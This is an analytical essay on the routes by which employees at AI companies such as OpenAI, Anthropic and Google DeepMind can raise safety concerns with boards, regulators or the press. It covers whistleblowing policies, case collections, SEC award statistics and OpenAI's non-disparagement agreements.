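# Why AI company employees take safety concerns to the public rather than to the board

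## What routes to the board does an AI company employee have?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build AI systems that many of their own researchers consider dangerous if developed carelessly. An employee who thinks their employer is being careless can tell a manager, use a reporting hotline, write to the board, go to a government regulator, or speak in public. The cases outsiders know about tend to be the public ones. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024).

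An AI company's board seldom settles safety concerns, even though a board, unlike a newspaper, can overrule the chief executive. This is partly because the routes to the board are longer than most people would expect and pass through many intermediaries.

### What a board can do, and what it knows

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors. The directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, set that person's pay, and approve the company's largest decisions. They act by vote, so a single director cannot order an engineer to halt a training run, but a majority can instruct the chief executive to delay a product and replace one who refuses. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned to the job within days.

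Boards do much of their work in committees. A board committee consists of directors and holds whatever authority the full board delegates to it. An audit committee, for instance, oversees the accounts and the outside auditors. Executives also set up councils and advisory groups, staffed by employees who answer to the chief executive, and a group's title doesn't reliably show whether it is part of the board. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and its members are not Meta's directors.

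Outside directors usually have other jobs. They meet several times a year and read papers that executives and their staff prepare, so most of what they know about the company comes from the people they are supposed to supervise. Delaware corporate law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, allows directors to rely in good faith on what officers tell them. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware's courts have also expected directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious warnings to the board. This requirement is modest, and directors have a great deal of freedom to decide which warnings the system passes on.

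An *internal channel* here means any route for raising a concern inside the company, including managers, legal staff, human resources and hotlines. A *board channel* is any route for taking a concern to the directors, such as a letter, a board committee, a hotline that reports to directors or a private conversation. *Executive filtering* means that executives decide which concerns directors hear about, and in what form. Some filtering is unavoidable, since no board can hear every disagreement about a test result. Filtering becomes a problem when the concern is about the executives themselves or a launch they have already approved.

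### How a concern travels through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 12, 2026) gives enough detail to trace how a concern moves through the company. Suppose an engineer believes a team is about to launch a model without finishing the safety tests that company rules require.

The engineer would normally start with colleagues and a manager. OpenAI writes that safety concerns are "often best raised and discussed through normal business channels" because judging them takes a lot of context, and it expects managers to escalate issues promptly. The manager can fix the problem, but can also talk the engineer out of the concern, let it drop, or pass it upward in milder words. The engineer may never learn what was passed on.

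The engineer can next go to Compliance, the department that checks whether a company follows the law and its own rules. They can do this openly or write anonymously through the Integrity Line. Compliance manages this 24-hour service, which began in April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026). Legal and human resources staff also take reports, but OpenAI lists them as recipients for misconduct, not for safety concerns.

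OpenAI investigates alleged *misconduct*, meaning roughly a breach of law or company policy. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it, gathers documents, conducts interviews, and promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. The investigator then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on an outcome. OpenAI sets no such deadlines for an *AI safety concern*, meaning a good-faith worry that the technology could cause harm, and states that its review of such a concern is not a formal investigation.

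The engineer's complaint could count as either misconduct or a safety concern. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but gives noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks from its models, as an example of a safety concern. Whoever reads the complaint first therefore has to judge whether the launch team broke the rules intentionally before anyone has investigated.

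On the safety track, Compliance consults subject-matter experts and reviews the procedure, asking whether the right people are making the decision with sufficient information. If so, Compliance can conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision with "appropriate stakeholder involvement", even if the engineer still thinks the decision is wrong. The experts may well have close ties to the launch team, since few people understand a given model's tests. OpenAI's description of the safety track doesn't include the conflict-of-interest check it describes for misconduct.

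Otherwise Compliance may escalate the concern, "as appropriate", to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Only the committee is made up of directors. OpenAI gives no rule for choosing among the three, and the policy lists no address for employees to contact the committee directly. A concern that reaches the committee will probably arrive as someone else's summary, and the committee then decides whether the full board needs to hear it. For misconduct, the equivalent last step is the board's Audit Committee, which OpenAI "may" notify depending on how serious the allegation is.

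OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) described a process for escalating certain categories of concern "directly to the Audit Committee". The current version appears to leave more to discretion, though practice may not have changed. The 2024 version also prohibited staff from trying to find out who had sent an anonymous report. In the current version, OpenAI instead assures staff that it cannot see the metadata that would identify the sender.

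*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a December 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, raised a more basic objection to the earlier system: reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any dispute. OpenAI now names Compliance as the manager of the process. Compliance staff are still company employees, so the change only partly answers the objection.

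An employee can also bypass these routes and speak directly to a director. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety and alignment employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, had been talking with board members and top executives about cross-company work to keep AI systems monitorable, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Such access depends on seniority, the subject of one's work and personal connections, so a junior engineer worried about a launch has much less of it.

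OpenAI also tells employees that they may go to outside authorities without notifying the company first. For example, they may report breaches of SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for advanced AI, to the state's Attorney General. But its policy lists unauthorised disclosure, "including media leaks", as an example of misconduct.

### Which of OpenAI's oversight bodies are part of the board?

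The Safety and Security Committee has not always been independent of management. Morris reported that when OpenAI created it in May 2024, Altman was to lead it with the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Several technical executives were also members at first. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who sits on the board, became its chair. The committee gained authority to delay a model's release until safety concerns had been dealt with.

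The committee's standing rose again in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed the new structure (Fortune, 2025). A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that develops and sells the products. According to the Foundation, the committee belongs to the Foundation's board and oversees safety and security practices at both organisations. In September 2026 the Foundation announced that the committee would be joined by Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since worked on AI evaluation for the US government. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's own board.

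On paper, an OpenAI employee can turn to a board committee dedicated to safety, which few technology workers have, and one of its members once did similar work at the company. His appointment is not a guarantee, however. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) called the committee's role "important and challenging", declined to endorse or criticise OpenAI's safety practices, and urged outsiders to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

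The Safety Advisory Group is made up of OpenAI staff. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, the group examines the evidence about a model's dangers and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. When Compliance sends a concern to the group, it has reached other staff but not the board.

It is less clear whether the Mission Advisory Council offers a route to the board. Korbak and colleagues addressed their October 2026 letter to it along with the committee and the group, and wrote that all three hold "oversight responsibility for safety". They did not say in the letter who sits on the council or what it can decide. OpenAI does not list it among the recipients in the Raising Concerns Policy, and the Foundation's September 2026 description of its safety governance mentions only the committee.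 The council's name suggests an advisory role. Until OpenAI publishes clearer information about it, there is no good reason to count a message to the council as a message to the directors.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, of September 2026, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models behave in ways it did not intend. The company also released six reports. This process could look like a reporting route, and it may deal with an engineer's worry about a model's behaviour, but it does not cover worries about how executives are running a launch.

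### Anthropic's officer and its trustees

Anthropic separates its channels by subject. Its *Voluntary commitments* lists an emergency alert system for incidents involving harmful use of its services, a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP sets out the safeguards the company commits to having in place as its models grow more capable.

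At the end of 2025, Anthropic published the rules for its anonymous reporting channel. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI industry whistleblowers, found that the document covers only noncompliance with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct, including ordinary violations of law, falls under policies that Anthropic had not made public. People can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside provider of reporting software. Research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models also seem to be allowed to use the channel.

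Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the RSP. In 2024 Anthropic gave that post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. A complaint about the RSP therefore goes first to a senior member of management, which is a clear case of executive filtering, though the officer does understand the subject. The October 2024 version of the RSP promised a way to take a report to one or more directors if it concerned the officer's own conduct, and it required the officer to update the board regularly on substantial cases. Both channels reach the board, but they are narrow. For everything else, the directors depend on the officer's judgment of which cases are substantial.

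Employees may not use the formal line much in any case. Asked in an online discussion how it works, one Anthropic employee said that in practice someone with such a concern would just post it in a suitable internal chat channel.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no close counterpart at the other companies. Anthropic set it up in 2023 to keep investors' interests from deciding everything, by letting trustees with no financial stake in the company elect a growing number of its directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees exert influence mainly by choosing directors, and Anthropic does not list the Trust among the places where an employee can take a safety concern. The Trust affects the board route indirectly, because an employee who reaches the board may find directors whom neither the founders nor the investors chose.

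### Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has no separate board to which employees could take safety concerns. It is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the directors who could overrule its leaders also answer for Google's search and advertising businesses. DeepMind has an AGI Safety Council, led by its co-founder Shane Legg, but that is a management body. Microsoft has a Responsible AI Council of senior executives. According to its 2024 transparency report on responsible AI, board-level oversight belongs to a committee that also handles environmental and social policy.

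Federal law guarantees employees at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta one channel to the board. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, requires the audit committee of a company listed on a US stock exchange to maintain a procedure for confidential, anonymous complaints from employees about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. An engineer can use this procedure to tell directors about suspected false revenue figures, but has to report a suspected unsafe model under the general code of conduct. There, the company promises that someone will look at the report, but not that a director will.

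The companies' published codes of conduct are similar. Each directs employees to a manager, human resources, or legal and compliance staff, and offers a line for anonymous reports. *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of a safety scorecard by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, identified Google's Code of Conduct as that company's relevant policy. It found a similar arrangement at the Chinese company Alibaba, where reports go to a compliance officer, and no public policy at Z.ai, another Chinese developer.

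xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, is the least visible of the six. It told the institute in July 2025 that it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private because the policy applied only to xAI employees, as the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) record. That is a weak reason, since every company's policy applies mainly to its own employees and OpenAI published one anyway.

| Company | Who receives a report | Anonymous? | Do directors see it? | Is the policy public? |
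|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers; Compliance, which runs the Integrity Line; for misconduct also HR, legal and security staff | Yes | If Compliance escalates a safety concern, or if alleged misconduct is serious enough | Yes; current version January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer for RSP violations; alert system and staff forum for other safety matters | Yes, for RSP violations | Through the officer's updates, or directly if the report is about the officer (2024 RSP) | In part, since the end of 2025 |
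| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Managers, HR, ethics and compliance staff, helpline | Yes | Legal guarantee for accounting and audit complaints only | General code of conduct |
| Microsoft | Managers, HR, legal and compliance staff, integrity line | Yes | Legal guarantee for accounting and audit complaints only | General code of conduct |
| Meta | Managers, HR, legal and compliance staff, reporting line | Yes | Legal guarantee for accounting and audit complaints only; the founder's votes can decide who the directors are | General code of conduct |
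| xAI (SpaceX) | Not public | Not public | Not public | No |

Companies also differ over who is in charge of the whistleblowing system. In the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), one company made its compliance or legal department solely responsible, while others named a board or audit committee together with compliance and human resources. The institute also asked whether the people who handle reports can open an investigation on their own or need management's approval first. This seems the more informative question, because the staff of a hotline that formally reports to a board committee may still need an executive's approval to investigate.

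### The campaign to publish the policies

Companies could fill most of these gaps in public knowledge but choose not to, and in July 2025 AIWI began a campaign to change that. Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German association for whistleblowers, issued a press release for the campaign that month, and a coalition of scholars and nonprofits signed on. In *AI Companies*, AIWI asks companies to publish information at two levels. At Level 1, a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, including the reporting channels, investigation procedures, timelines and protections. At Level 2, it publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation, and how many people left the company after reporting.

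AIWI scored six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral. All six disclose that they have some policy. Only OpenAI reached Level 1, and it published its policy after a public dispute over the restrictive agreements it had asked departing staff to sign. AIWI still gives Anthropic a "No" at that level, which is defensible given how much its published RSP rules leave out, though it looks harsh now that they are public. AIWI stresses that the scores measure openness, not quality, so a company could pass by publishing a bad policy. There is some independent evidence that quality varies. AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands in which Google's whistleblowing system ranked among the bottom three.

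Publishing a company's reporting policy would help its employees as well as outsiders. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors of leading AI companies and found that a large share did not know of, or did not understand, their own employer's reporting system. But publishing a policy does not make it binding. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's rules, AIWI pointed out that an internal policy creates legally enforceable rights only if it does so explicitly, and that the standard American employment contract, which either side can end at any time, usually preserves management's discretion.

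AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, had answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Alphabet and Meta did not reply when Transformer asked whether they would publish.

In a June 2024 open letter, current and former employees of AI companies called for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns about risk with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. OpenAI's Integrity Line offers anonymity, but it sends reports to Compliance. None of the six companies AIWI scored has reached Level 2, so outsiders cannot tell how many safety concerns raised through a hotline have reached a director.

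## Do employees who go public try internal channels first?

Employees who go public usually try internal channels first, as far as outsiders can tell. Most technology whistleblowers whose histories are public complained inside the company first, as did most of the company insiders whom the US government has rewarded for reporting financial wrongdoing. In a sample of famous whistleblowers from many industries, the share was closer to half. Nearly all of this evidence concerns complaints to managers and compliance staff, though, and it seldom shows whether a board member heard about them.

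### Six named cases and 16 anonymous ones

The most relevant collection of cases comes from AIWI, the nonprofit behind the campaign to publish reporting policies. AIWI searched for all known whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. It then focused on cases about AI safety or the companies that build the most advanced models, and had published 22 by March 2026. Six have a named whistleblower and 16 rely on anonymous sources. AIWI worked from public material such as news reports and congressional records. It invited the whistleblowers to comment, though some did not reply, and it did not contact the companies.

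Four of the six named people clearly used internal channels first. Jack Poulson spent about a month in 2018 asking Google to explain a censored search engine it was secretly building for China before he resigned and spoke out. Timnit Gebru, who studied AI ethics at Google, got her manager's approval for a paper on the risks of language models, but executives blocked it in 2020. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla before he went to regulators and the press. Shane Jones warned Microsoft that its image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures, and later reported it to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate.

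The other two cases are less clear, so four out of six is the safer count. In the post that launched the collection, AIWI wrote that internal channels came first in all six cases. On the collection's main page, AIWI says only that a majority began internally, and it labels two cases as external only: those of Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal documents, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024. The longer account in AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* mentions no earlier complaint to a manager or director. He may still have made one. Raising risks was part of his job on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, which makes it hard to separate his ordinary work from an internal report.

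Those four people worked at Google, Tesla and Microsoft. The only named case from OpenAI or Google DeepMind is the June 2024 open letter signed by Kokotajlo and others, and it is one of the two cases without a documented internal step. The named cases are therefore weaker evidence of how staff at the leading AI developers behave than the total suggests.

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* tracks 30 selected anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026 and classifies 16 as concerning AI safety. Based on the individual entries, 13 of those 16 are about OpenAI or xAI. Most reached the public through journalists at outlets such as Reuters, the Financial Times and the Washington Post. The number of sources per story ranges from one to more than 30, the latter for a story in which xAI workers described requests for child sexual abuse material in conversations with the company's chatbot, Grok.

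Some of these people had first raised their concerns inside the company. Former employees of X and xAI told the Washington Post that safety teams had "repeatedly warned management" that the companies' AI tools could produce such material. Engineers at Anthropic voiced unease internally when the Pentagon demanded that the company drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. For most of the other stories, AIWI's summaries don't record what the source did before talking to a reporter. AIWI may be right when it states in its launch post that the internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem in every case, but the summaries don't establish this.

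Journalists also have a good reason to leave this detail out, because it could help a company identify the source. If only three people complained to a particular manager, reporting that the source was one of them would narrow the search to three. One of the 16 stories is about OpenAI's security team using a custom version of ChatGPT to compare news articles with internal messages and identify who had access to the leaked information.

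Some of the sources did not work for AI companies. The story about government officials using Grok to look for anti-Trump sentiment in federal workers' messages came from federal employees and others who knew about the operation. A former Pentagon contracting official was the main source on xAI's defence contract. These people had no internal channel at xAI to try. At least four of the 16 cases depend wholly or partly on people outside the AI companies, so not all 16 are examples of employees bypassing their employer.

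### What a collection of public cases leaves out

Everyone in AIWI's collection ended up speaking outside the company. The collection leaves out cases where a manager fixed the problem or the employee gave up, because those cases never became public.

Most whistleblowers may try internal channels first even if few employees who complain internally ever go public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 employees have a serious safety concern. Of these, 200 tell nobody, 10 go straight to the press, and 790 raise it internally. Of those 790, 750 see the problem solved or let it drop, and 40 go public. A researcher who gathers every public case will find 50, of which 40, or 80%, began inside the company. But only about 5% of the employees who complained internally went public.

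Suppose that 7,500 internal complaints had ended quietly instead of 750. The researcher would still find the same 50 public cases, and the same 80% of those employees would have complained inside first. Public cases can help estimate the chance that someone who went public had first complained inside. Judging whether internal channels work requires the chance that an internal complaint gets resolved, and even a complete set of public cases contains almost no information about that.

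The same gap affects the evidence on boards. If an engineer privately raised a concern with a director, and the director persuaded the chief executive to delay a launch, neither the engineer nor the director would have much reason to publicise it. This must partly explain why employees seem to go to the board so rarely, but it is impossible to say how much while companies keep the outcomes of internal reports private.

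Selection also weakens AIWI's encouraging finding that all of the named cases had some impact on the company. AIWI counts increased public or regulatory scrutiny as impact, so almost any case well known enough to include would qualify.

### How often do whistleblowers elsewhere start inside?

The longest run of figures comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Under a 2010 law, the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. For eight years, the SEC stated in its annual reports how many of the rewarded insiders, mostly current and former employees, had first raised the matter within their organisation. Platt (2023) gathered the figures in *Going Dark(er)*.

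| Fiscal year of report | Rewarded insiders who first went inside | Does this include people who only understood that a supervisor or compliance officer knew? |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Over 80% | No |
| 2015 | About 80% | Yes |
| 2016 | About 80% | Yes |
| 2017 | Almost 83% | Yes |
| 2018 | About 83% | Yes |
| 2019 | About 85% | Yes |
| 2020 | About 81% | No |
| 2021 | Over 75% | Yes |

Some rows cover all awards up to that date and others cover a single year, so the eight figures are not independent. In six of the eight reports, the SEC's count of people who raised concerns internally first also included people who had said nothing but understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. An accountant who kept quiet because the boss was running the fraud could have been counted. This probably doesn't inflate the result by much, since the share was still around 80% in the two reports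 that left such people out.

The percentages apply only to insiders. In fiscal year 2021 the SEC rewarded 108 people, about 60% of them current or former insiders, according to Zuckerman and Stock's *SEC Whistleblower Program Attracts Record Number of Tips and Pays Record Awards*. Three-quarters of those insiders is roughly 49 people, or 45% of everyone rewarded. A summary on the legal news site JD Supra considerably overstates the result by describing the 75% as a share of all recipients.

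Rewarded whistleblowers are also a small and unusual minority. By the end of that year, the SEC had received more than 52,400 tips and had paid 226 people, or about 0.4%, by Zuckerman and Stock's calculation. Nobody knows whether the other tipsters reported internally first. Those who hope for an award have a financial reason to report internally and to mention it afterwards. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), taking part in an internal compliance system may increase the payment, although the programme doesn't require it.

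The SEC stopped publishing the internal-first share in its 2022 report, without explanation. Platt considered whether the agency was short of staff, didn't care about public accountability, had unreliable records, or wanted to hide something. If the records were the problem, the earlier figures would be doubtful too. The 2025 report also omits the share.

Internal reporting has worked in at least one publicly known case under the programme. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) describes an employee whose persistent complaints led the employer to investigate itself and report its misconduct to the agency. The employee received an award of more than $37 million. Without the award, outsiders would probably never have learned that the complaints had any effect.

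Securities fraud is an imperfect guide to AI safety. A compliance officer who hears about false accounts knows they are illegal, but may see nothing to investigate when an engineer raises a concern that the company is training a dangerous model too quickly, because doing so may be legal.

Beri and Baker (2026) looked beyond finance in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation and half outside it, but by their final report at least 83% had gone outside. At least two of the 30 were outsiders with no employer to report to, so the share of insiders who began internally was slightly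 higher, at around 55%.

This is well below the SEC's 80%, possibly because the kinds of cases differ. Government bodies account for 43% of Beri and Baker's sample, and intelligence is the most common industry. Someone planning to leak secret documents has a reason not to draw attention by complaining first. The sample is also small enough that a few different cases would have changed the figure noticeably.

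Beri and Baker acknowledge a selection problem in their lists, which contain only whistleblowers who succeeded in getting a report out, and mostly famous ones. But they point out that a 2019 study by Vandekerckhove and Phillips, which did not select for fame, also found people turning to more independent recipients with each attempt. Both studies are consistent with a drawn-out process in which people try one recipient, get nowhere and try a more independent one. I put more weight on that pattern than on either the 50% or the 80%.

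Surveys of whole workforces can include people who never took a concern outside their company. *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), from the compliance company Ethisphere, draws on more than 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies in 58 countries. Half of the employees who had witnessed misconduct had not reported it. Companies that let an outside firm question their staff about ethics probably take the subject more seriously than most, so the share across all companies may be higher. Employees who don't report misconduct internally seem far more likely to stay silent than to call a journalist.

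In a 2024 survey of large international businesses and public bodies by the accounting firm EY, 19% of employees and 43% of board members said they had held back a concern about misconduct in the previous two years. The employee figure is lower than Ethisphere's largely because it is a share of all employees, including those who saw no misconduct. Directors may come across more misconduct than other people, but the result still gives reason to doubt that a concern will be passed on once a director knows about it. Personnel Today reported that, in the same survey, 54% of those who had used a hotline had felt pressure not to.

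### Telling a manager is different from telling the board

These sources all treat "internal" as a single category, or nearly so. The SEC counted reports to supervisors, compliance staff and internal reporting systems together. Beri and Baker divide reports into internal and external in their results, and AIWI labels the cases in its collection in much the same way. An engineer who mentions a worry to a team leader over lunch and one who sends a memo to every director would both count as having tried internal channels first.

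The case details reveal little about whether employees approached the board. AIWI's summaries of Poulson, Gebru and Krupski mention managers, executives or the company in general, but not directors. Jones did write to Microsoft's board, but AIWI labels his first step "Internal", as it does for the other three. Among the anonymous cases, the clearest link to a board is the Wall Street Journal's March 2025 account of how OpenAI executives collected examples of Sam Altman's alleged lies before the directors dismissed him in 2023. Those executives had access to directors that few engineers have.

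The record is too thin to conclude that employees avoid boards or that boards ignore them. Suppose an employee told a manager about a concern, heard nothing for two months and went to the press. The employee may have distrusted the directors, or may never have thought of writing to them. The manager may have suppressed the complaint, or may have passed it to compliance staff, who included it in a summary for a board committee that decided to do nothing and never told the employee.

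To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would have to know whether the employee tried to reach a director, whether the concern arrived in recognisable form, and what the directors then did. None of AIWI, the SEC, or Beri and Baker reports all three. The evidence does show that, in most of the well-documented cases, employees gave the company a chance to address their concerns before going public.

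### What do AI insiders think of their internal channels?

Interviews can include people who have never reported anything. Many of AIWI's interviewees were unfamiliar with their employer's reporting system, and interviewees also had more specific doubts. One found it "uncomfortable" even to ask about the procedure. Another expected subtle, indirect consequences for using the official channels and thought outright dismissal less likely. Others suspected that a report would achieve nothing. AIWI did form a fairly good impression of the system at one company, which it did not name.

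These interviews show which worries exist, but not how common they are. AIWI has not said how many people it interviewed, and employees who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group are probably more suspicious of their employer than their colleagues are. The remarks are also about official channels in general, and an engineer who distrusts the hotline could still be willing to write to a director they had met.

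The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) summarises in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily identify problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. The study covers a much wider group than the leading AI developers, but it suggests that some concerns stall for these reasons before anyone makes a formal report.

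A survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University could eventually provide better numbers. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what concerns they might raise, what would stop them, which channels they would use and how their company evaluates concerns. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI plans to publish a report, but it was still recruiting participants when it last described the project and does not appear to have released any results.

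Keeping impostors out of the survey is difficult without asking for names, so AIWI recruits through selected routes, includes small questions that only an industry insider could answer, and checks for inconsistent responses. It promises that the survey collects no metadata, but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Employees who are anxious about being identified, whose answers would matter most, may notice the contradiction and stay away. The results will be much more useful for understanding boards if the survey asks separately about managers, hotlines and directors.

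## Can fear of retaliation explain going public?

*Retaliation* is harm that an employer does to an employee for raising a concern, from dismissal or loss of equity to quiet exclusion from work. Employees of AI companies have good reason to fear it, and most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Fear explains why people stay silent, hide their names or wait until they have left. It doesn't by itself explain why someone would choose a newspaper over the board, because speaking publicly usually exposes a person more than writing to a director does. People who go public must also expect the board to handle their concern poorly.

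### The price of criticising OpenAI after leaving

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly if it built AI that outperformed people at most valuable work. OpenAI asked him, like other departing staff, to sign a *non-disparagement agreement*, a contract promising not to criticise the company. He refused, even though he believed he would lose his *vested equity*, the shares or share-like units he had already earned.

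AIWI puts the value of Kokotajlo's units at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote at the time that he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, though he hadn't yet decided what he wanted to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so his refusal left him only partly free to speak.

Many employers offer departing staff extra money in return for a promise not to criticise them. OpenAI's agreement was harsher because it put at risk units that staff had already earned as pay. Former employees said that anyone who didn't sign within 60 days would lose their units, and that those who kept theirs could still be unable to sell them, because OpenAI controlled who could take part in the periodic sales. The agreement also required signatories to keep its existence confidential, so they couldn't explain their silence about the company.

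After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, Sam Altman apologised. He wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but that the provision should never have been in its documents. He added, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." He also said the company had already spent about a month fixing its exit paperwork.

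Vox then obtained hundreds of internal documents. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed some that threatened former employees' equity, and that the documents showed a pattern of high-pressure tactics to get people to sign. The signatures don't prove that Altman's statement was false, since a chief executive may not read every clause he signs, but they make it hard to treat the provision as a drafting error that nobody senior had seen.

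OpenAI promised not to enforce the agreements, but this didn't entirely remove the fear. William Saunders, a safety researcher who had resigned that February, had signed one to keep the right to sell his equity. OpenAI later told him it didn't intend to enforce the agreement. Even so, he told TIME in June that by giving an interview, "I might never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars." His worry makes sense, since a company can promise never to cancel a person's units and still decide who may sell them.

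It is unclear how many people the agreements silenced. According to a post on the online forum LessWrong, cited by AIWI, they had bound more than 500 former employees for life, and only five had been publicly confirmed as released. The actual number released is probably far higher, because a person who receives an email cancelling an old agreement has little reason to announce it.

These agreements are strong evidence that OpenAI's former staff had something to fear, but weaker evidence about the choice between the board and the press. The threat applied to people who criticised the company after leaving, and nothing in the known terms punished a current employee for writing to a director. Because the agreements made speaking publicly riskier and left the risk of writing privately to the board about the same, an employee who mainly feared losing equity should have found the board more attractive.

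### Did OpenAI's contracts also block reports to regulators?

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* published a letter that lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had sent to the SEC. It referred to a formal complaint about the company's employment agreements. The law firm representing them, Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto, listed four alleged violations in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

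- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves contained securities violations.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

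The consent requirement, if the lawyers described it accurately, is the most relevant to fear of retaliation. An employee who needs the company's permission to report it must first tell the company who they are and what they plan to report, and few people would ask for permission on those terms.

The lawyers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure agreement, and to make the company tell past and current employees about the violations and their right to report. They also asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and order it to correct the "culture of secrecy". These were one side's demands in a dispute, and the SEC's receipt of a complaint doesn't mean that it agreed.

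Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, has campaigned against restrictive nondisclosure agreements for more than a decade. He said in a statement that OpenAI's agreements "appear to cast a chilling effect" on whistleblowers, ABC News reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. OpenAI did not immediately comment on the whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC.

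On August 1, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive language and how many SEC investigations it had faced. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had agreed. Even a complete answer about the requests would have been hard to interpret, because zero requests could mean that nobody wanted to report anything, that people reported without asking, or that fear of the restrictions had stopped everyone who considered reporting.

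The complaint, like the exit agreements, concerns barriers to speaking outside the company. It helps explain why an employee might distrust OpenAI's promises of protection, but it doesn't show that the company penalised people for approaching directors.

### What the Right to Warn signatories asked for

Kokotajlo and Saunders were among the 13 people who published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on June 4, 2024. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who didn't work at either company, endorsed the letter.

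Fear of retaliation is one of the arguments in "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence," but it comes late. The signatories first argue that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and say they do not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient to change this." At the time, OpenAI's commercial business answered to the board of a nonprofit, and Anthropic had its Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the remark applies to the boards that were supposed to be different.

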